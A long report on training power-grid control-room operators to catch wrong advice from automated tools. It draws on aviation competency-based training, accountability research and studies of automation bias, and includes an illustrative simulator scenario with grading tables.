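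In **independent verification**, a second person checks the condition of the equipment separately, usually after the first has finished. A verifier who finds breaker 41 open will catch the slip, but only after the power has moved. A verifier who reads the day's list will also find that Line C's predicted flow exceeds its real limit, and the operator can then reverse the change. But if Line B failed before the reversal, Line C would be overloaded. If the tool recommends opening a breaker tomorrow, the second person can check the plan today from the network's flows and limits, without seeing the tool's answer. There may not be time for that when a decision is due in five minutes.

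**Three-way communication** catches misheard instructions. The operator tells a colleague at the substation to open breaker 14, the colleague repeats the instruction, and the operator confirms that the repetition is correct. If the colleague misheard "14" as "40", the operator can correct the mistake. At Kuosheng, communication with the operators at the control board became the most likely source of error once software was interpreting the procedure, so three-way communication may become more valuable as tools take over other work. But it does not check whether the recommendation behind the instruction is right. It can catch the outdated limit only if the operator also explains the reason for the switching, including the expected flow and limit on Line C, and the colleague happens to know that the limit has changed.

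**Stopping when unsure** means pausing the job, leaving the equipment in a safe state and getting help. It is the right response once someone notices that the list shows 240 and the tool shows 300. It doesn't help an operator who feels certain, as operators tend to when the recommendation, the simulation and the screen agree. Stopping works differently on a grid than at a workbench because the predicted overload on Line A remains while people investigate. Trainers should therefore teach a safe way to stop. In this case, the operator can redispatch generation instead of opening the breaker. Redispatching costs money but gives the engineers time to correct the limit.

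### How strong the evidence for these tools is

The evidence that these habits catch wrong automated advice is indirect. The simulator experiments compared kinds of procedure, and none assigned some crews to use peer checking or self-checking and others not to. The main reason to expect three-way communication to catch misheard numbers is that both people can hear an error in the repetition. If the error is a wrong limit inside a tool, the repetition can be accurate and neither person will hear a mistake.

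The best support comes from the crews who did more than agree with each other and compared the software's conclusions with alarms and board indicators outside the procedure. But Roth and O'Hara observed crews in their first training with a system that still had faults, and they had no comparison group. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training does not prevent automation bias even in teams, which is a reason to doubt that a second person helps merely by being present.

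A plant's own records would not show whether peer checking reduces errors either. If errors fell in the year after a plant introduced it, the cause might be new equipment, better procedures or a change in what staff reported. Records also leave out the wrong recommendations that nobody caught.

Utilities can test peer checks in a simulator. Trainers would give every crew the same wrong recommendation about Line C, then ask the peers in half the crews to check the tool's screen and the peers in the other half to look up the day's limit. With 12 crews in each group, a difference between 4 crews catching the error and 8 could easily be chance. With 30 in each, a difference between 9 and 21 probably would not be. Few utilities have 60 crews, so several would have to run the same scenario and pool their results.

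## Automation management as a pilot competency

Airlines treat automation management as a separate skill from general habits such as self-checking, and instructors grade it in a simulator. Grid trainers can borrow much of this method, although there is little evidence that it produces better pilots, and instructors often disagree about grades.

### What counts as a competency

Pilots have traditionally trained by practising set tasks, such as landing with a failed engine or abandoning a take-off. Competency-based training develops broader abilities that pilots can apply to faults they have never practised. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2020) defines a competency as an aspect of performance that reliably predicts success on the job. Instructors can observe it in a person's behaviour.

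ICAO defines the pilot competency for automation as "Controls the flight path through automation" and lists six observable behaviours for it. The pilot uses the systems that suit the conditions, detects deviations from the intended path and acts on them, manages the path safely and efficiently, and keeps to it while handling other tasks. The pilot also "selects appropriate level and mode of automation in a timely manner" and "effectively monitors automation", including automatic mode changes.

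Words like "appropriate" and "effectively" leave a lot to the instructor's judgment, so an airline has to add the conditions and the standard. For example, "monitors automation" might become "notices within five seconds that the autothrottle has changed mode, during a descent with a radio call in progress". ICAO also asks training organisations to observe each trainee several times and to write an evidence guide, which lists practical examples of what an instructor should expect to see.

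### Evidence-based training

Airlines apply these competencies to experienced pilots through evidence-based training, which IATA's *Flight Path Management Recommendations* (2026) defines as developing and assessing a trainee's overall capability across competencies instead of measuring single manoeuvres. (IATA is the airlines' trade association.)

Trainers first use operational data to choose scenarios. IATA counted 270 fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025 and attributed 63 of them to errors in manual handling or flight controls, which is a reason to include manual flying. AvBuyer (2023) reports that a group at EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, identified more than 100 problems in how crews interact with automation, including complacency and over-reliance. An airline that found these problems in its own flight records would build scenarios around them.

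Instructors then grade each competency from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 means the pilot needs more training, concentrated on that competency. A Boeing training director told FlightGlobal in 2026 that instructors can now tell a pilot "You didn't know your procedures" when they would once have said that the take-off went badly.

The grade can still point to the wrong cause. According to Halldale's *EBT Review Reveals What Really Works in Pilot Training* (2025), Michael Varney, who runs the training consultancy Salient, found that first officers who got low grades for procedures usually knew the procedure but were distracted or deciding under pressure. Varney recommends relying more on the instructor's account of what happened than on the grade.

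### Newer guidance from the United States and Europe

None of ICAO's six behaviours requires pilots to say in advance what the automation will do. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that US airlines don't have to follow, comes closer. It recommends that pilots be able to anticipate normal modes and describe how each one affects the aircraft, knowledge the Asiana crew lacked. It also recommends practice with partial failures, failed sensors and situations that no checklist covers.

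The FAA wants crews to check that the inputs and outputs of automated systems are reasonable, because these systems "are correct in most cases, but sometimes wrong". It cites a 2015 IATA document in which pilots failed to notice 44% of a sample of input and usage errors. Airlines should also decide beforehand when the monitoring pilot takes over, for example when the other pilot has not corrected a deviation after two challenges.

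Procedures can get in the way of monitoring. One airline required crews to make a passenger announcement as the aircraft passed through 10,000 feet, when they were likely to be changing radio frequency and receiving a new altitude. The airline dropped the rule after a review. A utility could make the same mistake by requiring operators to log each recommendation as soon as they accept it, when they should be watching the line.

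In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal on AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and it includes guidance on human factors. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

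In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery in the human role, and warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. A specialist quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* noted that Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires staff to have a sufficient level of AI literacy. A crew could meet this general duty without learning where its own forecast goes wrong.

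### A draft competency for system operators

A grid version could read "Manages the grid with the help of automated advisories", with four behaviours:

| Behaviour | Closest aviation guidance | What an instructor would see |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the right level of support | ICAO: choosing a suitable level and mode of automation | The operator uses a tool inside its operating envelope and can say why |
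| States what the tool should do next | FAA: anticipating modes | The operator gives a figure and a time before the next update |
| Detects departure | ICAO: detecting deviations from the intended path | The operator compares the tool with a source it doesn't depend on and reports a mismatch |
| Reverts in time | FAA: restoring the previous state or disconnecting | The operator changes to another method while a remedy can still work |

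The FAA doubts that levels of automation mean much in practice, because pilots switch the autopilot, autothrottle and other systems on and off in many combinations that can't be ranked from low to high. Similarly, a control room operator may have good reason to use an overload prediction but ignore the breaker change recommended with it, so "level of support" has to mean which tools the operator uses for which decision.

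"Departure" also means something different for an advisory tool. When an autopilot goes wrong, it moves the aircraft, and the instruments show the movement. A wrong recommendation has no effect until an operator accepts it, and the screen may look reassuring afterwards. Operators therefore have to look for a mismatch before they act as well as after. Turning the tool off is easier, since the operator only has to decline the advice. To avoid rewarding disuse, instructors should credit operators for declining it only when they had evidence against the tool.

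### One graded scenario

This scenario is untested, and its figures are invented. At 17:00, Line A carries 470 megawatts against a limit of 500, and rising demand adds 2 megawatts a minute. Two tools could help. Engineers have tested the switching tool only with Line D in service, and Line D is out for repair. The redispatch tool has no such restriction. It gives sound advice to move 40 megawatts of generation, which will take 20 megawatts off Line A within five minutes.

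At 17:05, the trainer freezes the readings that feed the redispatch tool, but the meter on the network diagram keeps working. From then on, the tool shows that no further action is needed.

| Time | Line A on the meter | Line A in the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 17:00 | 470 MW | 470 MW |
| 17:05 | 460 MW | 460 MW |
| 17:10 | 470 MW | 460 MW |
| 17:15 | 480 MW | 460 MW |
| 17:20 | 490 MW | 460 MW |
| 17:25 | 500 MW | 460 MW |

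A second redispatch would also take five minutes to work, so the operator has to order it by 17:20. If the operator waits for the SCADA alarm at 17:25, Line A will reach 510 before the flow drops. As a realistic distraction, a colleague phones about an outage request from 17:08 to 17:14.

| Behaviour | Meets the standard (3 or higher) | Needs training (1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Selects the right level of support | Accepts the first redispatch and leaves the switching tool alone because Line D is out | Uses the switching tool, or rejects both tools without a reason |
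| States what the tool should do next | Says by 17:05 that the tool should show about 480 MW at 17:15 | Gives no figure, or forgets the redispatch (500) or the rising demand (450) |
| Detects departure | Reports before 17:20 that the tool and the meter disagree | Notices only when the alarm sounds |
| Reverts in time | Works from the meter and orders more redispatch by 17:20 | Orders it later, or keeps waiting for the tool |

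Operators should routinely state the figure they expect, so that the trainer doesn't have to prompt them during the run. ICAO allows instructors to add an oral assessment for anything they could not observe, so after the run a trainer can ask an operator who stayed silent what they expected to see.

Separate grades help instructors match retraining to the mistake. An operator who spots the mismatch at 17:16 but orders the redispatch at 17:23 understands the tool and needs practice in working backwards from a limit. One who predicted 500 needs to review how redispatch changes the flow. An operator who missed the mismatch during the phone call may need to hand such calls to a colleague. The next session should use a different fault.

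The utility can also borrow the FAA's idea of deciding in advance when to take over. If the rule is to stop using the tool once it differs from the meter by more than 15 megawatts, the operator would take over at about 17:13, seven minutes before the deadline. With a 35-megawatt threshold, the operator would not take over until after 17:22, too late to prevent the overload.

### Where the aviation model fits poorly

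Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so an airline can learn from every other airline that flies it. Each control room has its own combination of tools, network model and limits. All utilities could use the same four behaviours, but each would have to write its own evidence guide and rewrite it when a tool changes.

Utilities also have less data for choosing training scenarios. NERC's count of lost energy management functions covers only programs that stopped, not programs that gave plausible but wrong advice. Utilities that use the same vendor's product could pool their cases of wrong advice.

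Airline pilots typically return to the simulator for assessment once or twice a year. If a utility tests its operators on a tool every two years and engineers retrain the tool every six months, then by the next test an operator's grade will be for a version four retrainings old. Trainers should therefore record the tool's version beside the grade.

### Does it improve performance?

Supporters of evidence-based training cite results from airlines. Varney says that one airline's check failures fell from 3.4% to 0.4% as soon as it introduced the training, and that another's runway safety incidents fell by 65–70% within three years. Salient advises these airlines, and neither figure comes with a comparison group. The first result is also suspiciously fast. Pilots are unlikely to improve that much overnight, but a new grading system can immediately change what counts as a failure. The fall in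 runway incidents is better evidence because it concerns real flights, but other safety measures may have contributed.

In a paper for ICAO's 2025 assembly, the United States and the international pilots' federation argued that nobody had run trials comparing ICAO's version with conventional training, and that no data showed it was at least as good. They cited an ICAO survey in which 52% of the 67 countries that replied had not adopted the method at all. The assembly's technical commission supported a science-based approach and passed the paper to expert groups, according to ICAO's report of the session. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA remained unconvinced and intended to begin its own review in 2026. The FAA does support the principles through a voluntary programme that has let US airlines adjust their training to their own data since 1990.

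The lack of trials is a reason to test the draft grid competency before relying on it, but it doesn't justify returning to a list of set tasks. According to the US paper, the two approaches have never been fairly compared.

### Do instructors grade consistently?

Frank Steiner, whose company conavitra works on instructor standardisation, analysed 2,662 ratings that instructors gave to videos of pilots. The airline had already set the correct grades. According to Halldale's *EATS Data* (2025), only 67.7% of instructors saw a training need when there was one, and that figure includes those who named the wrong competency. When there was no training need, 28.2% saw one anyway.

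The arithmetic for Dziho's voltage alarms applies here too. Suppose 10 of 100 operators need retraining. Instructors with Steiner's error rates would flag about 7 of those 10 and 25 of the other 90, so only about a fifth of the flagged operators would need the training. If three instructors graded each operator independently and a flag required two to agree, they would catch between 7 and 8 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 17 others. That is better but still poor, and if the instructors shared a misunderstanding of the standard, their errors would not be independent.

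How well instructors agree depends on what they have to judge. *The NOTECHS+* summarises a study by O'Connor and colleagues in which 105 instructors from 14 European airlines rated non-technical skills, such as decision-making, in eight filmed scenarios. The instructors agreed well on broad categories, but their agreement on pass or fail was either very high or very low. In *Subjectivity Challenges in Evaluating Observable Behaviors in CBTA*, Guimarães and Rodrigues (2025) warn that evaluators' subjective judgments can make grades less reliable.

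Training the instructors may help, though the evidence is weak. *Gold Standards Training and Evaluator Calibration of Pilot School Check Instructors* compares ten instructors' grades with reference grades before and after practice. The results were mixed, and the test had no untrained comparison group.

Grid trainers can avoid some of the problem by grading things that leave a record. In the Line A scenario, the simulator logs which tool the operator used and when they ordered the redispatch, and a recording captures the figure they predicted. Two instructors should agree on whether the order went out by 17:20, even if they disagree about whether the operator "effectively monitors automation".

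## Making operators answer for their decisions

A simulator log can record that an operator ordered a redispatch at 17:20, but not why, so a trainer has to ask. Several experiments suggest that people check automation more carefully when they expect to explain their decisions, though the effect depends on what they have to explain and to whom. Requiring a reason only when an operator rejects advice could increase automation bias.

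In this research, accountability means expecting to explain one's decisions to someone. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes it from responsibility, which is an obligation. An operator can be responsible for Line A for 20 years without anyone asking why they accepted a particular recommendation.

### Experiments with automated aids

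Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation. In one, from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students with no flying experience do simulated monitoring and tracking tasks with an automated aid. Some students were held accountable for their speed, accuracy or overall performance, while others were not held accountable for anything.

Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, report that students held accountable for accuracy or overall performance made fewer omission and commission errors and verified the aid's output more often. Students who verified more also made fewer errors. The paper lists no such gains for students held accountable for speed, which should concern any control room that judges operators by how fast they clear alarms. The accountable students responded as quickly as the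 others, but their checks were probably much easier than comparing a breaker's recorded position with the flow on its line.

Another experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 undergraduates an aid for telling friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

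Experienced airline pilots responded differently. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues told one group of pilots that they would monitor and evaluate how the pilots used the automation, then ask them to justify it in an interview. For the other group, they switched off the monitors, pointed the camera away and said the data computer had broken down. The two groups performed about equally well.

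In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that pilots who said after the experiment that they had felt more accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer omission errors. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the experimental groups, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable. Mosier and her 2012 co-authors conclude that professionals have to adopt accountability as their own standard, and that imposing it may not work. Airline pilots may also feel accountable already, so an interview may add little. System operators might respond similarly.

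*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to reduce automation bias in people choosing job applicants with AI advice. Telling them that they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more, but telling them about the system's errors did. Writing "the operator remains responsible" into a procedure is therefore unlikely to change much.

Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is present. Forty people played a resource-sharing game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures: the resources the player shared, the player's score and the partner's score. These measures are closely linked, so the results are closer to one finding than three. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, by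 León, Chiou and Wilkins, describes a 40-person experiment of the same design and reports that people who expected to justify their strategy shared more and took more time. Greater sharing does not show that people would catch the partner's mistakes.

### Who asks, and when

In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability, most of which did not involve automation. According to Wilkins, they found that accountability helped most when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to explain it, and when they did not know their audience's views. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people also need to respect the audience and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. He said most other forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

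People who know what their audience thinks can just agree with it, while those who don't know must anticipate several possible objections, so they look for evidence on both sides. An operator who knows that the shift supervisor championed the switching tool can easily justify a decision by saying they followed the tool.

Wilkins doubts that the condition is realistic, since people at work usually know who will judge them. But an operator can know the supervisor well and still not know what the supervisor thinks of a particular breaker change. Supervisors can preserve that uncertainty by asking about sound and unsound advice in the same neutral way and withholding their opinion until the operator has finished.

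The wording of a request for an explanation may matter too. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, contrast "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do". They think such small changes can alter how people respond, but note that researchers have not fully investigated this.

### Answering for results

Outcome accountability means judging people by results, regardless of how they made their decisions. On the grid, those results often depend on luck. Suppose an operator opens breaker 14 on the tool's advice without noticing that Line C's limit has fallen to 240 megawatts. Line C overloads only if Line B then fails. If Line B fails on one afternoon in 500, the mistake has no visible consequence on the other 499, and a supervisor who looks only at results will never ask about it. The operator on shift when Line B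 fails will have to answer for a mistake that colleagues may have made many times.

Patil and her co-authors describe laboratory evidence that favours process accountability, in which people answer for how they decided, over outcome accountability, in which they answer for the results. Process accountability led people to search for information more thoroughly and made their probability estimates better calibrated. One proposed reason is that outcome accountability raises stress beyond a useful level without showing people how to do better.

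The longest experiment found the opposite for accuracy. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 1,000 volunteers in a ten-month forecasting tournament to four groups. The volunteers answered up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. One group was held accountable for its accuracy, another for following guidelines on good forecasting, a third for both, and a control group for neither.

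All the accountable forecasters did better than the control group. Those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over the ten months. Chang and colleagues had expected this because people who must follow standard practice have less freedom to find out what works as conditions change. But the process group's explanations were more useful to other people, whose accuracy improved when they read them. The group that answered for both was more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the accuracy group.

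The forecasters had no automated aid to over-trust, and every question eventually had a clear answer. A demand forecast can also be checked against what happened. A supervisor can take the 50 hours in which an operator adjusted the forecast and compare the tool's errors with the operator's. If the tool missed by 400 megawatts on average and the operator by 340, the adjustments are helping. Operators can reasonably answer for the results of their forecasts, and their explanations can help the next crew. When an operator changes a breaker to prevent an overload, there is usually no result to judge, because the overload might never have happened anyway. In those cases, operators should answer for how they checked the advisory.

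### Answering for the check

A control room could require operators to be able to say which evidence they used, where they found it, and what would have changed their decision. This directs their attention to things they control, such as reading Line C's limit for the day, rather than things they can't, such as whether Line B fails.

Operators who must justify their decisions may learn to do so by routine. Patil and colleagues point out that in most laboratory studies, people weren't sure what their evaluators considered a good method, so they had to think broadly. Companies usually have an approved method, and employees can follow it without thinking. If the approved answer is "I ran the power flow simulation", operators will run it every time, even when the simulation uses the same outdated limit as the tool.

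A useful question about an operator's decision has no standard answer. An operator can answer "Did you check the recommendation?" with a routine yes, but has to know something about the particular recommendation to answer "What did you look at that the tool had not used?"

### A written reason only for rejections

The drawback of asking for a written reason only when an operator overrides the tool is that operators never have to explain accepting its advice. Some managers may still prefer this rule because overrides are rare, which keeps the log short, and because it may discourage operators from rejecting good advice on a hunch.

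The earlier example of 200 advisories, ten of them wrong, shows which operators end up explaining their decisions in writing. One operator accepts every advisory. Another catches six of the wrong ones but also rejects 20 sound ones.

| | Accepts everything | Catches 6, rejects 20 sound ones |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 7.9 |
| Explanations if only rejections need a reason | 0 | 26 |
| Explanations if a reviewer asks about one decision in ten, whatever it was | 20 | 20 |

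The better operator writes 26 explanations and the worse one writes none. A manager reading the log would see none of the ten errors and might take the worse operator's blank record as a sign of good work.

A company that questions operators only when they reject the tool's advice also signals that it expects the tool to be right, so agreeing becomes the safe choice. The rule discourages checking too, because a check takes a few minutes and, if it finds an error, the operator must also write an explanation.

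Whether errors rise depends on which rejections operators give up. If the second operator gives up half of the good rejections and half of the bad ones, total errors rise from 7.9 to about 9. If the operator keeps all six catches and rejects only five sound advisories, the total falls to about 5.7. The rule could help a crew that rejects too much but has good evidence for its correct rejections. It is a poor choice where the problem is automation bias, because operators who accept advisories without checking them have nothing to write. None of the experiments above compared a one-sided rule with a two-sided one, so this conclusion rests on the arithmetic and the research about audiences.

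Requiring a written reason for all 200 decisions would be even-handed, but operators would soon be copying the previous entry. Asking about a random tenth afterward requires fewer explanations, and any decision might still be chosen. The purpose is to make operators expect, while they are deciding, that they may have to explain the decision. Sampling is a poor way to find errors, because a one-in-ten sample has only about a 34% chance of including any of the four wrong advisories that the second operator accepted.

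### Defensive decisions, workload and blame

People held accountable for their decisions may protect themselves instead of thinking harder. *Do the Right Thing* reports that, in a simulated meeting about advertising copy, accountability could lead advertising professionals to emphasise information that their key audiences would accept over the most accurate information. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla similarly argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating a third party's preferences can worsen decisions. In a control room, operators might accept advisories defensively under a supervisor who likes the tool, or reject them defensively after a colleague gets into trouble for following it. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts distinguishes between changing what people say they think and changing how they think. Trainers can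 check the simulator log to see whether operators opened more of the relevant readings or only gave better explanations.

Extra explanations could also slow operators down in an emergency. The evidence on workload and speed is thin and mixed. Accountable students in the flight simulation were no slower, and people who expected an interview in Wilkins's experiment did not rate their workload significantly differently, but León and colleagues found that accountable people took longer. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. If so, asking for more explanation without allowing more time could produce only hastier explanations. An operator with five minutes to relieve Line A should not have to write anything until the line is safe. Expecting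 to be questioned later takes no time during the event, although the checking it encourages does.

An operator's later explanation of a decision depends on memory, which is unreliable. Mosier et al. (2012) mention a "phantom memory" effect among pilots in simulators, an example of people seeing what they expect to see. Some AutoCAMS students misremembered the readings they had opened. A reviewer should have the screens and readings from the time of the decision available, and should not assume an operator is lying if their account differs from these records.

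The most serious objection is that operators could be blamed unfairly. When a tool uses yesterday's limit, the engineer who maintains its data can prevent the error far more easily than an operator with five minutes to spot it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak automation bias, in which people don't consult readily accessible evidence against the advice, and strong automation bias, in which they know of such evidence and follow the advice anyway. It describes the weak form as plausibly negligent. An operator who had no accessible evidence against the advice showed neither form.

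Design can also weaken an operator's sense of responsibility. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that this could erode accountability. A screen that offers only "yes" or "no" to each proposed step could easily have this effect. A fair review would therefore ask the engineers why the tool had the wrong limit and the managers why the day's list was on a different screen, as well as asking the operator why they didn't open the list.

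Chang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who feel watched can monitor their own behaviour so closely that they perform worse. Utilities should therefore keep reviews of operators' decisions separate from discipline, and ask about a few decisions in detail instead of demanding constant proof of attention.

### A debrief that includes accepted advice

Trainers can try this first in the simulator. Before a drill with 20 advisories, they tell each operator that they will discuss four decisions afterwards, without saying which. They pick the operator's response to the one wrong advisory, to a sound advisory that the operator rejected (if there was one), and to enough accepted sound advisories to make four. At three minutes each, the discussion takes 12 minutes.

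The conversation takes place before the trainer reveals which advisories were wrong. It can start with "Help me understand how you decided on breaker 14", followed by "What would have changed your mind?" The operator's answer and the log then determine the follow-up:

| Decision | Operator's explanation | What the trainer does next |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound advice | "The tool is usually right." | Praises the result, but practises finding the day's limit |
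| Accepted wrong advice | "I read the list, and it still said 300." | Confirms this from the log, then asks why the list was out of date |
| Rejected wrong advice | "I don't like opening that breaker." | Explains that this was luck, and asks what evidence was available |
| Rejected sound advice | "The limit had dropped to 240." | Checks whether the operator used another day's list |

The first and third operators got the right result for poor reasons, so a debrief that covered only wrong results would miss both. The second followed a wrong recommendation after a proper check, so retraining that operator would not fix the fault before the next shift.

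The debrief gives operators a reason to check but doesn't teach them what to check. Mosier et al. (2012) say that airlines need both a culture that supports accountability for decisions and enough training for pilots to know which indicators to check. Trainers should therefore teach the tool's known failures first.

Operators know that trainers are watching them in a simulator, so a debrief may change little there but still matter on shift. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last. The forecasters' gains continued for ten months, but the forecasters were accountable the whole time. A utility could start reviewing a sample of live decisions from half its crews, then compare the two halves on how often operators opened an independent source before accepting a recommendation. If the difference disappears when the reviews stop, the operators were responding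 to the reviewer and had not formed a habit.

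## Training or interface design as the remedy

A utility can try to prevent errors with automated advice by teaching its operators or by changing what its tools show them. The argument for changing the tools runs as follows:

1. Operators who miss an error often know that the tool can be wrong. They miss it because their attention is elsewhere.
2. What operators learn in a course fades before the next one.
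3. A display works on every shift, at the moment of the decision.
4. A utility should therefore improve its displays before it spends more on training.

The claim about attention has the best support. Some AutoCAMS students opened every reading that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and still followed it, so another lesson on which readings to open would not have helped them. The claim about fading is plausible, but the AutoCAMS experiments left at most a week between training and test.

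The claim about displays is the weakest, because a warning can be on the screen without affecting what anyone does. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla relied on design alone. The driver in the first fatal US crash involving its Autopilot system, in 2016, had ignored several alerts to keep both hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to install software that made alerts more prominent and suspended automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers received no training, only a written summary that they could skip. Four months later, US regulators opened an investigation into the updated software. The 2016 crash shows that people can ignore an alert even when their lives depend on it, though private motorists know much less about automation than system operators do.

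The case for training starts with the limits of displays. Designers can add a warning only for a failure that somebody has thought of, and operators may take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well. A label showing that a reading is 30 minutes old helps only if operators know which recommendations depend on that reading. Many tools also come from vendors, so a utility may wait months for a new screen, whereas a trainer can write a lesson within days of finding a fault.

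### Instruction about bias, prompts and a second person

*Automation bias and errors* (2000) reports an early experiment that tested both remedies at once. Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of simulated flight as in the earlier experiment, again with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions. Forty-eight students worked alone. The rest worked in pairs, in which the second person did multiplication problems but shared responsibility for monitoring. Half the students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

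The students also received one of three kinds of training. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 |
| "You must check" | 3.31 |
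| Lesson on automation bias | 2.59 |

The lesson on bias cut commission errors by about a third. The order to check, the prompt and the second person made no reliable difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that people remember the lesson when the aid gives an instruction, but not when it fails to alert them.

Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias therefore holds if "prevent" means "eliminate". Students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, but a one-third reduction is worthwhile for a few minutes of teaching. The result for the prompt and the second person is less certain because the experiment divided 96 crews among 12 combinations of conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

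NASA ran a parallel simulation in which all the pilots worked in two-person crews. It therefore could not show whether pairs do better than individuals, but Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem.

Newer studies also suggest that general instruction is not enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions were error-free. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial shows that it didn't make them immune to the errors,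 but not whether they would have done worse without it.

Training can also make people less likely to accept wrong advice without making them less likely to reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. The public followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% and the cadets at 3.9%, but the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. The academy selects its cadets, so the difference between the groups may not be due to training.

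### What a better display can change

A display can change how willing people are to accept advice in general, or it can make them better at telling good advice from bad. Calibrated reliance requires the second effect, which seems harder to achieve through design.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), richer interfaces changed how often people followed AI advice but did not help them tell right advice from wrong. The advice was right 75% of the time. With one version of the interface, people accepted 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. With another, they accepted 77.4% and 64.6%, so the gap was about 12 points in both cases.

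In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), designs built around a recommendation made people more willing to accept it, although their overall performance stayed the same. Experts were better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones, but their willingness to accept them shifted just as much. A utility that measured only accuracy would miss this shift.

There is a clearer rationale for displaying an independent reading beside the recommendation, along with how often each is right. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. Told how reliable each source was, the students chose which engine to shut down. They generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they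 don't look at the other evidence, rather than because they look at it and discount it. However, these students had no other tasks, and the AutoCAMS students who looked at the readings without taking them in show that a reading in plain view may not be enough.

#### Alarms with degrees of certainty

A likelihood alarm indicates how probable a problem is, for example by separating "possible" from "probable", which can help operators divide their time. In the earlier example, 2% of 10,000 buses were stressed, and the voltage model raised 969 alarms, of which 152 were correct. If the crew has time to check 300 alarms and they all look alike, it will find about 47 stressed buses.

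Suppose the program labels 150 of the alarms "probable", and 100 of these are correct. The other 819 are "possible", and 52 of them are correct. A crew that checks every probable alarm and 150 of the possible ones will find about 110 stressed buses, more than twice as many as it would find in the same time by checking alarms at random.

The benefit depends on whether the labels are accurate. A tool working from wrong data can still show high confidence because it calculates its confidence from the same data.

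#### Explanations

Explanations meant to help people judge advice can make it more persuasive whether or not it is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that look for flaws in software, also summarises research on people, which found that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online workers on questions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion made more mistakes than people who saw none. This was true whether the suggestion was a bare label or came with written reasoning or highlighted text. With the bare label, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and online workers on 75.5%.

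By this account, "Opening this breaker relieves Line A at the lowest cost" is a poor explanation, because the operator would have to redo the calculation to verify it. "This assumes Line G is in service" is better, because the operator can check it with one phone call.

#### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they accept its advice, for example by making them decide before they see the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such designs reduced over-reliance on AI.

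The form of the intervention matters. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts to think harder in AI-assisted writing. People missed errors least often with the "Assumptions" version and most often with "WhatIf", and this was the only statistically significant difference between versions. A utility therefore can't assume that every such prompt will work.

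Deciding first also takes time. If an operator receives 20 recommendations a shift and needs three minutes to form a view on each, the rule takes an hour. A control room could reserve it for actions that are hard to reverse and not due within minutes.

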